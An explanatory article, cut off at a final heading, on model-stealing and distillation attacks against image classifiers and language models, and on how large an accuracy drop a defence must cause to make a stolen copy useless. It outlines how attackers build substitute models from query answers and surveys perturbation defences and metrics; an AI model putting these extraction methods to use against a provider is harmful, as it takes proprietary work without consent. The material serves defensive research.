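# When a defence against model stealing has succeeded: how large an accuracy drop makes the attack useless

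## How a model is stolen and what a defence tries to do

Model stealing, or model extraction, is an attack on the secrecy of a machine learning model. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or its training data and can do only what any customer can: send inputs and read the answers. From enough answers the attacker trains a second model that behaves much like the first. The model under attack is the target model, and the copy is the substitute model. (Researchers also write "victim" for the one and "clone", "surrogate" or "knockoff" for the other.)

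Model stealing exists because companies sell access to models while keeping the models themselves secret. Building a good model takes labelled data, expertise and computing time. An attacker who copies it gets much of the result without most of the expense. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counted 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers.

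Many defences are meant to make the attacker's copy of the model, called the substitute, perform worse. Researchers usually judge these defences by the accuracy drop, which is the substitute's accuracy without the defence minus its accuracy with it, in percentage points. They have not agreed on how large a drop counts as success.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a company sells access to a classifier that names the breed of a dog in a photograph. An attacker wants the same ability but has no large collection of labelled dog photographs. In an example from *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019), the attacker starts with pictures of cats.

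The attacker sends each cat picture to the service and stores the answer with it. An answer such as 60% beagle and 30% collie is wrong for a cat, but it carries information about how the classifier responds to ears, muzzles and fur. The attacker then picks a network, often one that somebody else has already trained on public images, and trains it on the cat pictures until its outputs match the stored answers. Finally, the attacker tests the substitute on photographs of dogs whose breeds are known.

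Knockoff Nets, an attack that Orekondy and colleagues published in 2019, follows this procedure with images from a large public collection. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists one result in which the target classified 78.8% of test images correctly and the substitute, after 60,000 queries, classified 76.2% correctly.

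The attacker wants a copy that is accurate on the inputs the target was built for, such as dogs, but can only train it to agree with the target on the attacker's own queries, such as cats. Most defences exploit this difference. In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) write the two goals as separate objectives, one over each distribution of inputs. They consider theft generally inevitable if the two distributions are close enough and the attacker can make enough queries, because the target has to answer honest customers well and the attacker's queries look just like theirs.

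### What the attacker sends and what comes back

How close the distributions are depends on the attacker's data. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues distinguishes four kinds:

- Original data is the data that the owner used to train the target. An attacker who holds it is in the strongest position, and probably an unusual one.
- Problem-domain data comes from a similar distribution, such as other people's photographs of dogs, or other faces if the target recognises faces.
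- Non-problem-domain data has the same format but unrelated content. The cat pictures belong here, as would street scenes.
- Artificial data includes random noise and images that the attacker generates, for instance with a network that searches for inputs on which target and substitute disagree.

The boundaries between these types of data are not firm. Experimenters often split one dataset between owner and attacker. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses 60% of each dataset to train the target and a separate 20% for the attack. Under the strict definition, the attacker's share is problem-domain data because the target was not trained on it, but the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues counts it as original data because both parts come from the same distribution. Attacks that rely on artificial data, with no real images, usually need millions of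 queries, while attacks that use real images mostly stay under 50,000.

Services also differ in how much detail their answers give. The simplest answer is a single label, such as "beagle". Many services return a probability for each class, which can also show that "basset hound" was a close second. Some add an explanation, typically a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the decision. More detailed answers produce more accurate substitutes. The 2023 survey lists two versions of an attack that uses artificial data, each making 20 million queries to a target with 95.5% accuracy. The substitute reached 88.1% accuracy when the target returned only probabilities, and 92.3% when it also returned explanations.

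### Three measures of a copy

The target is f, the substitute is g, and the test inputs are x₁ to x_N, with correct labels y₁ to y_N. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute gets right:

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity is the share on which the substitute gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong:

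fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Transferability concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Take M inputs that both models classify correctly, and alter each xⱼ into an x′ⱼ that fools the substitute. Transferability is the share of these that fool the target too:

transferability = (1/M) · Σ 1[f(x′ⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ)]

The three can differ widely. Here is an invented test set of ten dog photographs, with answers from a target and two substitutes, A and B. Wrong answers are in italics.

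| Photo | True breed | Target | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beagle | beagle | beagle | beagle |
| 2 | beagle | beagle | beagle | beagle |
| 3 | beagle | *collie* | beagle | *collie* |
| 4 | collie | collie | collie | collie |
| 5 | collie | collie | *pug* | collie |
| 6 | collie | collie | collie | collie |
| 7 | collie | *pug* | collie | *pug* |
| 8 | pug | pug | pug | pug |
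| 9 | pug | pug | *beagle* | pug |
| 10 | pug | pug | pug | *collie* |

The target and A are each right on eight of the ten photographs, so both have an accuracy of 80%. But they make their mistakes on different photographs and agree on only six, so A's fidelity is 60%. B is right on seven, an accuracy of 70%. It repeats both of the target's mistakes and differs from the target only on photograph 10, so its fidelity is 90%.

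To measure transferability, the attacker alters the six photographs that A and the target both classify correctly until A misclassifies all of them. If the target also misclassifies two of the altered photographs, A's transferability is 2/6, or 33%. B and the target both classify seven photographs correctly. If the attacker alters these until B misclassifies them all, and the target also misclassifies six, B's transferability is 6/7, or 86%.

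Suppose A is the substitute that an attacker gets from an undefended service and B is the one from a defended service. The accuracy drop is 10 points, so by that measure the defence has had some effect. But fidelity has risen by 30 points and transferability by more than 50, so the defence has helped an attacker who wanted a faithful replica.

Real attacks show a similar gap between fidelity and transferability. The 2023 survey reports fidelity of 61–89% and transferability of 96–97% for an early attack by Papernot and colleagues. According to *D-ADD* (2025), copies built to prepare adversarial examples are much less accurate than other copies, because the attacker wants to trace the target's decision boundaries rather than perform the target's task.

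Papers still report accuracy most often, though it means little without the target's own accuracy for comparison. Anyone who can query the target can compute fidelity on any data, because it requires only the target's answers, not correct labels. Transferability is the hardest to compare across papers because larger alterations transfer more easily, and the largest permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 in the 12 papers for which the 2025 review collected settings.

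### Catching the thief or spoiling the copy

Some defences do not make the substitute model any worse. A monitor checks the stream of queries for signs of an attack, such as unusual distances between successive inputs. A watermark is a hidden behaviour, such as an odd answer to a secret input, that passes into any model trained on the target's answers and lets the owner prove the theft later. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups these as methods that supply signals or evidence without stopping the extraction.

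Such defences are judged by how often they catch a thief and how often they accuse an innocent party. The substitute's accuracy is either not considered, or higher accuracy counts in the defence's favour. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) requires, as part of its definition of a successful watermark, that the copy lose almost no accuracy.

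The question of how large an accuracy drop is enough applies only to defences that try to worsen the substitute. *Man of Steal* (Oliynyk, 2023), a thesis on attacks against image classifiers, adds that a defence can also make an attack less efficient by forcing the attacker to send more queries. Most research, however, has focused on perturbation defences, which alter the target's inputs or outputs so that a substitute learns less from its answers.

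The mildest perturbations round the probabilities or withhold everything except the label. Honest users still get the same top answer, but so does the attacker, who can train on labels alone. Stronger defences give some answers that are wrong. Prediction Poisoning, another method from Orekondy and colleagues, returns a weighted average:

returned answer = (1 − α) · true probabilities + α · misleading probabilities

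The defender chooses the misleading part so that a training step on it points as far as possible from the step the true answer would produce. Raising α harms the copy more but also makes the service less accurate.

Adaptive Misinformation, a defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, tries to degrade answers only for attackers. It relies on classifiers being less confident about inputs unlike their training data, as a dog classifier is when given cat pictures. If the highest class probability for an input falls below a threshold, the defence treats the query as suspicious and answers mostly from a second network trained to be wrong. Other queries get the ordinary answer. On a dataset of flower photographs, the substitute reached 14.3% accuracy under this defence and 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, while the target stayed at about 91% under both. The comparison applies to attackers whose queries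 are unlike the target's training data.

Guo and colleagues build the defence into the target's training instead. They train the target alongside a simulated thief and adjust it until its answers move the thief's parameters away from the direction correct labels would move them. The target learns to give answers on unfamiliar inputs that help the thief little.

### The same idea for language models

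When the target is a language model, the attack is usually called distillation, the target is the teacher, and the substitute is the student. The attacker sends prompts to the teacher, collects the text it generates, and trains the student to assign each token (a word or part of a word) in that text as high a probability as possible. The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the worked steps before the final answer, because the student can learn from it how to break a problem down. Accuracy here means the share of benchmark problems that the student solves.

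A defender can no longer just make small changes to a list of class probabilities, because the output is prose that a customer will read. One approach is to rewrite the reasoning trace after the teacher has produced it. Ma and colleagues use another language model to do this, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the final answer while making the trace less useful for training a student model. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a rewriting method that aims to keep the trace's information for readers.

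The alternative is to interfere while the teacher is writing. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the odds with which the teacher picks each next token:

score of a token = (log of its probability under the teacher)/τ + λ · Δ

Here τ is the usual setting for randomness, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Δ estimates how much learning that token would harm a student. The defender does not know the attacker's student, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy. To estimate Δ, the defender copies the proxy and shifts the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as arithmetic. A token is harmful if the worsened copy gives it a higher probability than the original proxy does, because a student that learns to imitate it moves in the same direction. The teacher then produces harmful tokens more often wherever they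 are still plausible continuations.

Providers already use some defences in this family. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI showing users only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning.

### As low as possible, but how low is enough?

Behind most of this work on classifiers stands one formal objective. Kariyappa and Qureshi stated it in 2019, and Guo and colleagues used the same form four years later:

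minimise accuracy(g), subject to accuracy(f) ≥ T

Both accuracies are measured on the task the target was built for. The defender may lower the target's accuracy, but not below T, which protects honest users. A provider who cannot tolerate any loss sets T at the undefended accuracy.

The floor sets a number for what is good enough for customers, but the objective has no number for how bad a substitute must be to be useless to a thief. Suppose T is 90% and two defences both meet it, one leaving the substitute at 70% accuracy and the other at 60%. The second ranks higher under the objective. It would also rank higher if the figures were 89% and 88%, or 12% and 11%, and in none of these cases can the provider tell from the ranking whether the stolen model is worth having. The objective only ranks defences, and researchers have reasonably used it to show that a new method beats an old one.

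Descriptions in words come closer to what a provider needs. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues write that a defence's success is "not a binary state" and that it often suffices to degrade the copy until it is useless to the attacker. Usefulness is the right quantity, but this description gives no way to measure it. Work on language models is no more definite. Savani and colleagues ask that the student do worse than it would have done if trained on the teacher's ordinary output, which a drop of one point would satisfy. Ma and colleagues write the requirement as an inequality, in which the student's accuracy must fall by more than δ while the teacher's falls by at most ε. They describe δ as "some large" margin but give it no value.

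## The accuracy drops that researchers have counted as success

In the thesis *Man of Steal*, Oliynyk tested whether mild perturbation defences protect an image classifier. They lowered the substitute's accuracy by three points at most, and Oliynyk had to judge whether that was enough. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. One target, a small network called SimpleNet, classified 91.8% of the test images correctly. The other two were versions of a larger network, ResNet-34. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 93.6%, and the one trained first on a much larger image collection reached 97.1%.

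The targets returned only labels, so a defence could mislead the attacker only by changing some of them. One defence altered the picture before the target classified it, another altered the target's output, and a third did both. Oliynyk tuned each to change only about 1% of labels, so an attacker who sends 1,000 queries gets roughly ten changed labels.

The strongest attacker in the experiment had the target's own training images and knew its architecture. The weakest had no real images, queried the target with pictures from an image generator and trained a different network on the answers. Each attacker tried budgets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000 queries. For each attacker, the three targets, three defences and five budgets give 45 comparisons between a substitute trained on a defended target's answers and one trained on an undefended target's answers. The counts and averages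 below were calculated from the thesis's results.

| | Strongest attacker | Weakest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in accuracy | 1.54 points (50.26% to 48.72%) | 2.88 points (71.97% to 69.09%) |
| Largest gain in accuracy | 1.04 points (88.54% to 89.58%) | 3.39 points (77.10% to 80.49%) |
| Comparisons with a fall | 27 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| Comparisons with a gain | 18 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Average change | 0.00 points | +0.27 points |

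On average, the defences had no effect on the performance of the strongest attacker's substitute models and slightly improved that of the weakest attacker's. Oliynyk found the effects too small and too unstable to recommend any of these defences, and added that even the larger drops in performance did not stop the attack from succeeding. How far performance must fall to make an attack useless is, according to the thesis, an "open, subjective and case-dependant" question, but a 3% drop is probably too small in many cases.

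The 3% in that remark means percentage points, and it is the largest accuracy drops in the experiment, rounded up. Oliynyk did not base it on what an attacker might want to do with the model. The thesis does set one minimum, that a substitute should lose more accuracy than the defended target does, but a defence can meet this minimum and still leave the attacker with a good model.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the same group (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) later trained 180 substitutes against each of these three targets and concluded that stealing attacks probably endanger owners considerably more than earlier work had shown. One reason is that their attacker who had no real images did well with 45,000 queries or fewer, whereas earlier attacks of this kind had used millions. If substitutes stolen from undefended models are better than researchers had assumed, a drop of three points leaves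 the thief with a better substitute than they had assumed too.

### Five percent and twenty percent

In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues made a table of attacks and defences and rated each pair that somebody had tested. They rated a defence as partly effective if the attack's performance fell "only slightly (less than 5%)", which implies that a fall of 5% or more could count as mitigating the attack. They gave no reason for the figure and did not say whether they meant percentage points or a percentage of the original performance. The difference is small for a substitute with 80% accuracy, which would fall to 75% under the first reading and 76% under the second. A substitute with 40% accuracy would fall to 35% or 38%, a drop of 5 points or only 2.

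The marks also depend on who ran the test. The researchers who invented the Knockoff Nets attack reported that returning only a label, without the probabilities, had a limited effect on it, but *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reported that this defence mitigated the attack. The survey's table has both marks in one cell. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that researchers may put more effort into whichever side they are promoting, the attack or the defence.

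A much higher figure appears in one of the earliest papers on perturbation defences. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a defence called Reverse Sigmoid, which distorts the probabilities in an answer but usually leaves the same class on top:

returned probability = α · [p − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(p)) − ½)]

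Here p is the true probability of a class, s is the S-shaped logistic function and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The expression that β multiplies is positive when p is above ½ and negative when p is below it, so the defence lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. β sets the size of the distortion, γ sets its steepness, and α rescales the results to add up to 1. With suitable settings, two different true probabilities produce the same returned value, so the attacker cannot recover the true probability just by reversing the formula.

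To choose β and γ, Lee and colleagues looked for settings that caused at least a 20% accuracy drop for an attacker with 19,200 queries. From those, they took the setting that kept the returned probabilities closest to the true ones. This reverses the usual objective, since they fixed the damage to the attacker and minimised the distortion for honest users. The search required a minimum accuracy drop, but they did not explain why they chose 20%.

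Their results suggest that they meant percentage points, measured from the defended target's accuracy rather than from an undefended substitute's. The defended target had 87% accuracy and the substitute 66% on a collection of clothing pictures, 81% and 60% on a set of film reviews, and 51% and 31% on a set of photographs called STL-10. The gaps are 21, 21 and 20 points, as one would expect if the search selected the mildest setting that left the substitute 20 points below the target.

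Measuring the loss as the gap between the target and the substitute overstates the defence's effect, because a substitute usually falls short of its target even when there is no defence. The overstatement is largest on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The defended target gave the same answer as the original on practically every test image and the substitute did so on 2%, which Lee and colleagues list as a loss of 98 points. Without the defence, the substitute agreed with the target on only 48% of images, so the defence accounts for 46 of the 98 points.

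The attacker can also shrink the drop by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the top label of each answer. On CIFAR-10, the substitute agreed with the target on 82% of images without the defence. The defence reduced agreement to 40%, a loss of 42 points, when the attacker trained on the probabilities, but only to 78%, a loss of 4 points, when the attacker used the top labels alone. Lee and colleagues still count the smaller loss as a partial success for the defence, because the attacker needed 19,200 queries to reach a level of agreement that unaltered probabilities would have given after 4,800.

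A loss of 20 points is sometimes impossible. One of the CIFAR-10 targets classified only 22% of images correctly under the defence. Guessing among ten equally common classes gets 10% right, so a substitute that matched this target could lose only 12 points before it did no better than guessing.

### Down to guessing

A provider might instead judge a defence by the substitute's final accuracy. The most demanding standard is then the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to it. Against seven attacks that use only artificial images, their defence held the substitutes to between 10.6% and 14.9% accuracy. They stated only the usual objective and did not set near-chance accuracy as a threshold.

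Model-Guardian first tries to recognise artificial images. Image generators leave faint traces. To bring these out, the defence feeds each query to a pretrained network and calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. Three detectors examine the resulting pattern. Yang and colleagues trained one on images from a stealing attack and the other two on images from two different types of generator. If any detector flags the query, the defence treats it as malicious.

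When a query looks malicious, the defence gives a deceptive answer by adding the same amount r to every class probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With three classes and r = 0.5, the true probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.56, 0.23 and 0.21. The order stays the same, so an honest user who triggers a false alarm still gets the right top label, but the answer contains much less information about how the classes compare. Once a user has sent 50,000 queries, the defence stops serving them if more than half of those queries looked malicious.

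Most of the protection comes from detecting the attacker and ending the service. When Yang and colleagues removed the deceptive answers and kept the rest of the defence, substitutes reached only 14–19% accuracy, compared with 53–62% for the five strongest attacks when they kept only the deceptive answers. A larger r added little protection. For one of these attacks, the substitute had 53.5% accuracy at r = 0.5 and 53.6% at r = 2.

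The attackers in these tests had planned on 20 million queries, but the defence could stop them after 50,000, or 0.25% of that number. The near-chance figures therefore show mainly that these attacks fail when the provider closes the account early, and are little evidence of how much perturbed answers lower a substitute's accuracy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, and the deceptive answers would then be the main remaining obstacle.

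Requiring near-chance accuracy has a justification that drops of 5% and 20% lack, though Yang and colleagues do not state it. A substitute that guesses has learned nothing usable about the task. But the requirement is too strict. A classifier that is wrong half the time may be worthless to a business, and on CIFAR-10 its accuracy would still be 40 points above chance.

What counts as "near" is also unclear. On CIFAR-100, where random guessing is 1% accurate, the most successful attack against Model-Guardian produced a substitute with 9.6% accuracy. That is only 8.6 percentage points above chance, but almost ten times the accuracy of guessing.

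The final accuracy and the size of the drop can give very different impressions of the same defence. The weakest of the seven attacks reached 35.2% on CIFAR-10 without a defence and 10.6% with Model-Guardian, a drop of 25 points. The strongest fell from 94.0% to 14.9%, a drop of 79 points. Both attacks ended with a useless classifier, but the weakest had produced a poor one even without the defence.

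In their work on language models, Ma and colleagues had one language model propose instructions for rewriting reasoning traces, and scored each instruction by how much it lowered the accuracy of a group of stand-in students. The search selects for larger drops but has no threshold for a large enough drop, so they never needed a value for δ, the drop they require in the student's accuracy.

The best instruction brought students' accuracy below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems, with a reported reduction of up to 61.3%. A student that ended just below 20% would have started at about 80% if that figure is in percentage points, or about 50% if it is a relative reduction.

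### One defence under every threshold

Yang and colleagues also tested Reverse Sigmoid, the defence by Lee and colleagues, against the same seven attacks on CIFAR-10, so one defence can be judged by all the standards. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| Attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute | Drop in points | Drop in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 35.18% | 26.39% | 8.79 | 25% |
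| MAZE | 45.60% | 36.42% | 9.18 | 20% |
| DFME | 88.10% | 67.84% | 20.26 | 23% |
| DFMS | 91.24% | 73.90% | 17.34 | 19% |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02% | 69.08% | 24.94 | 27% |
| Dual Student | 91.36% | 74.41% | 16.95 | 19% |
| QUDA | 86.94% | 62.69% | 24.25 | 28% |

Reverse Sigmoid mitigates all seven attacks under the survey's 5% rule, whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the undefended substitute's accuracy. It succeeds against three if the drop must be at least 20 points, and against five if it must be at least 20 percent. It fails against all seven if the substitute's accuracy must be close to guessing. The requirement by Ma and colleagues can't be applied until somebody chooses δ.

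The unit can change which attack a defence appears to handle better. Reverse Sigmoid lowered the accuracy of DFME's substitute more than twice as much as that of DaST's in percentage points, but slightly less as a percentage of the original accuracy. Authors often don't state which unit they use. Yang and colleagues, for example, list a "decline rate" of 19.30 for a substitute whose accuracy fell from 35.18% to 15.88%. "Rate" suggests a proportion, but 19.30 is the difference in points, and the relative fall is 55 percent.

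Some researchers summarise such results as a "defense success rate", which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists among the common measures. It is the proportion of attacks that a defence keeps from reaching a predefined threshold of accuracy or fidelity. The survey does not specify a threshold, so researchers who report the rate have to choose the level of accuracy or fidelity below which a defence counts as successful.

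That decision can determine the result. Suppose an attack succeeds if the substitute reaches 75% accuracy. Reverse Sigmoid keeps all seven substitutes in the table below that level, so the defence's success rate is 100%. The rate falls to 71% with a threshold of 70%, and to 29% with a threshold of 60%. A provider with no defence would also score 29% at the 60% threshold, because DaST and MAZE stay below 60% even against an undefended model. A researcher could raise the rate just by adding more weak attacks to the test. A success rate is therefore informative only alongside its threshold and the rate for an undefended target.

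### When is a drop real?

Before anyone asks whether a drop of two or three points is large enough, they should check that it isn't an accident of measurement. Accuracy on a test set is an estimate. A different set of photographs from the same source would give a slightly different figure, and the difference between two accuracies inherits the uncertainty of both. If both substitutes have an accuracy near p and the test uses n images, chance alone will keep the measured difference within the following margin in 95% of cases:

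margin = 1.96 · √(2 · p · (1 − p) / n)

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin is 1.96 · √(2 · 0.7 · 0.3 / 10,000), or about 1.3 points. At 96% it is about 0.5 points, because accuracies near 100% vary less. With 1,000 test images, the margin at 70% would be 4 points, and a 3-point drop could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the two substitutes' mistakes are independent. In practice, both substitutes are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones, which makes the comparison more precise. The margin then depends on the share of images that exactly one substitute classifies correctly. At an accuracy of 70%, independence would make this share 42%. If it is actually 20%, the margin shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.9. Few papers report this share, so the formula is a cautious default.

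By this formula, only two of the 45 changes in the strongest attacker's accuracy reported in the thesis exceed their margins, and one of those two is a gain. At a 95% level, about two of 45 comparisons should exceed the margin even if the defences have no effect. The largest fall, 1.54 points at an accuracy of about 50%, barely exceeds its margin of 1.4 points.

For the weakest attacker, 21 of the 45 changes exceed the margin, far too many for the choice of test images to explain. But in 13 of those 21, the substitute became more accurate. Oliynyk suspects that the defences changed more than 1% of labels on the artificial pictures, because they were tuned on CIFAR-10 images. That could make the changes larger, but wrong labels should mostly lower a substitute's accuracy.

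Much of the pattern is more likely due to variation between training runs. A network starts from random values and sees its training images in random order, so two substitutes trained on identical answers end up with somewhat different accuracies. The thesis's tables give one figure for each configuration and no measure of spread, but the figures suggest this kind of variation.

Each undefended substitute serves as the baseline for all three defences. If its accuracy is unusually high by chance, all three will appear to work, and if it is unusually low, all three will appear to help the attacker. The three defences moved accuracy in the same direction in 21 of the 30 combinations of attacker, target and budget. If each defence were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, independently of the others, the expected number would be seven or eight.

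The largest fall in the experiment comes from a combination like this. The weakest attacker sent 5,000 queries to the pretrained ResNet-34, and the three defences lowered the substitute's accuracy by 1.5, 2.9 and 2.5 points. But the results in the 2025 paper by Oliynyk and colleagues also show that the undefended substitute's accuracy fell from 72.0% with 5,000 queries to 70.5% with 10,000 and 69.0% with 20,000, although more queries should raise it. They suggest that the artificial pictures are too alike for extra ones to teach the substitute much, which could explain why accuracy levelled off but hardly why it fell by three points. The baseline at 5,000 queries was probably a lucky run, and if so, the defences did not cause all of the drop that prompted the question about 3%.

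Variation between runs can go into the same formula. Let s be the standard deviation of a substitute's accuracy from one training run to the next, written as a fraction, so that one point is 0.01. Let k be the number of runs with the defence and also the number without it:

margin = 1.96 · √(2 · p · (1 − p) / n + 2 · s² / k)

The 45 changes in the weakest attacker's results have a typical size of about 1.5 points. If the defences had no effect, an s of about one point would produce changes of that size. With that s, one run on each side, 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 70%, the margin is 3 points, more than double the margin from test images alone. The largest fall, 2.88 points, is just within it. Five runs on each side would reduce the margin to about 1.8 points, because averaging cancels out some of the variation between runs.

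The estimate of s is rough and comes from one small set of experiments, but it suggests that a single pair of runs cannot reliably reveal a drop below about 3 points in this setting. Substitutes trained on more varied images may differ less from run to run. If s were 1.7 points, the margin would be almost 5, and the survey's 5% line would be defensible as the smallest drop that one pair of runs can reliably detect. The survey does not justify the line that way, and a provider could not use such a limit to judge whether the stolen model is still useful.

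Yang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the averages, but not the spread. The omission hardly matters for Model-Guardian, whose drops on CIFAR-10 range from 25 to 79 points, but it matters for some of the defences they compared it with. Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, lowered the substitute's accuracy by 2.9 points against DaST and 2.6 against MAZE. Both drops would be real if accuracy varied between runs by one point, but if it varied by two, the margin of error for five runs would be about 2.8 points, and the drop against MAZE could be chance.

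## What the attacker could have had without stealing

An accuracy drop that is too large to be chance may still not show whether the attacker gained anything by stealing the model. Suppose a defence lowers the accuracy of a stolen dog-breed classifier from 80% to 70%. The classifier is still valuable to an attacker who could otherwise only have guessed, but an attacker who could have downloaded a free one with 72% accuracy has wasted the query fees.

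In most research, the attacker wants a model that performs the target's task well. Such an attacker could also get a model without stealing one, and the theft is worth only what it adds to the best alternative available at a similar cost. If the stolen model is no more accurate than that alternative, and no cheaper, it is useless to that attacker.

This argument doesn't apply to attackers who want a faithful replica or a model for preparing adversarial examples, because accuracy isn't their aim. For other attackers, a stolen model that is no better than the alternative is useless, but a better one may be useless too. If the alternative has 30% accuracy and the stolen model 45%, both are probably too poor to sell. The provider also rarely knows who the attacker is, and so has to guess what the alternative is.

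Researchers already rely on this reasoning when they describe attackers. The defence paper *QUEEN* (2024) assumes that the attacker has little data and computing power, since "otherwise the adversary can train the model independently". But evaluations usually leave out what the attacker could have had without stealing. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual test for language models compares a student's performance with and without the defence.

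### Candidates for the alternative

An attacker with labelled examples can train on them directly. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a CIFAR-10 target with 95.5% accuracy. A network trained on a tenth of the target's training images reached 79.2%, and one trained on half reached 92.1%. These networks learned from the target's answers, but true labels gave nearly the same accuracy, so an attacker who had the same images and their true labels could have done about as well without stealing.

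A public model may already perform the task. More often it is only the starting point for the copy, as *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) assumes. The model the attacker could have trained without stealing should then start from the same public network. If it starts from random values while the copy starts from a pretrained network, some of the accuracy attributed to the theft comes from the pretrained network. Better public models also make this alternative more accurate over time, so a target can become less worth stealing even without a defence.

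For a language model, the obvious alternative to stealing is the student before distillation, which the attacker already has. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defence settings on a student that was already a capable open model, because a real attacker would probably start with one. It measured each defence by dividing the student's score after distillation with the defence by its score after distillation without it. This ratio leaves out the student's score before distillation, so the same value can describe a strong defence or a weak one.

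One of Jiang's defences replaced 30% of the teacher's answers with plausible wrong ones, and the student's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Jiang counts the ratio of these scores, 0.93, as little protection, but the ratio leaves out the student's score before distillation. If that score had been 7.5, the defence would have removed 0.57 of the 0.70 points that distillation added. If it had been 6.0, the defence would have removed 0.57 of 2.20 points.

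The alternative should also get any further training the attacker plans. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment with a small student whose teacher used antidistillation sampling, the defence by Savani and colleagues. When the defence was set to low or mild strength, the student caught up with one taught by an undefended teacher after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. The defence may never have removed what distillation had taught, or reinforcement learning may have made distillation unnecessary, in which case there was little to protect. Testing a student that had the same reinforcement learning but no distillation would help to tell these explanations apart.

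### The share of the advantage removed

A simple ratio can express the comparison. It is an illustration, not an established metric. Let S0 be the substitute's accuracy without the defence, Sd its accuracy with the defence, and B the accuracy of the attacker's alternative:

R = (S0 − Sd) / (S0 − B)

The numerator is the accuracy drop. The denominator is the stealing advantage, which is how much more accuracy the attacker would get from stealing an undefended model than from the alternative. R is the share of that advantage that the defence removes. If S0 is 80%, Sd is 70% and B is 60%, stealing would have added 20 percentage points and the defence removes 10, so R is 0.5.

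R reaches 1 when the defended substitute is only as good as the alternative. The accuracy drop that makes a stolen model useless is therefore S0 − B, which varies between attackers. A threshold of 5 or 20 points is right only if S0 − B is that size, and requiring accuracy close to random guessing is right if the attacker could otherwise only guess.

For example, in tests by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Reverse Sigmoid lowered the accuracy of DisGUIDE's substitute by 24.9 points, from 94.0% to 69.1%. The table shows R for four attackers. The accuracies for attackers with labelled images come from Shafran and colleagues, so the R values that combine them with this drop are approximate.

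| What the attacker already has | Alternative (B) | Stealing advantage (S0 − B) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and would have to guess | 10.0% | 84.0 points | 0.30 |
| A tenth of the training images, with labels | 79.2% | 14.8 points | 1.7 |
| Half of the training images, with labels | 92.1% | 1.9 points | 13 |
| All of the training images, with labels | 95.5% | −1.5 points | no meaning |

The defence removes less than a third of what an attacker with no images gains by stealing. If the attacker has a tenth of the images, the defence leaves the substitute ten points less accurate than a model the attacker could have trained without stealing.

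A rational attacker never ends up ten points worse, because they can use whichever model is more accurate, so their final accuracy is the higher of Sd and B. (Likewise, if a student ends below its undistilled starting point, the attacker can go back to the original.) An R of 1.7 therefore protects the provider no more than an R of 1. A drop of 15 points would have been enough against this attacker. The other ten points added no protection and may have harmed honest users.

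The attacker has to test both models to choose the better one. With 200 labelled images, the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% is about 6 points, so even a small test would usually reveal a ten-point difference. An attacker with no labelled images might keep the worse model.

In the last row, the alternative is better than the undefended substitute. Stealing gives the attacker no advantage for the defence to remove, so R is meaningless and the size of the drop is irrelevant. This case is probably common in experiments with weak attacks. For example, DaST's substitute had only 35.2% accuracy without a defence, and anyone with a few thousand labelled images could train a much better model without stealing.

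R becomes unreliable when the advantage is small. In the third row, lowering S0 by one point would double R, and training runs can easily differ by that much. A report of R should therefore also give the difference between Sd and B in points. In that row, the substitute is 23 points worse than the alternative, and a one-point error hardly changes that.

### How much the target's answers add

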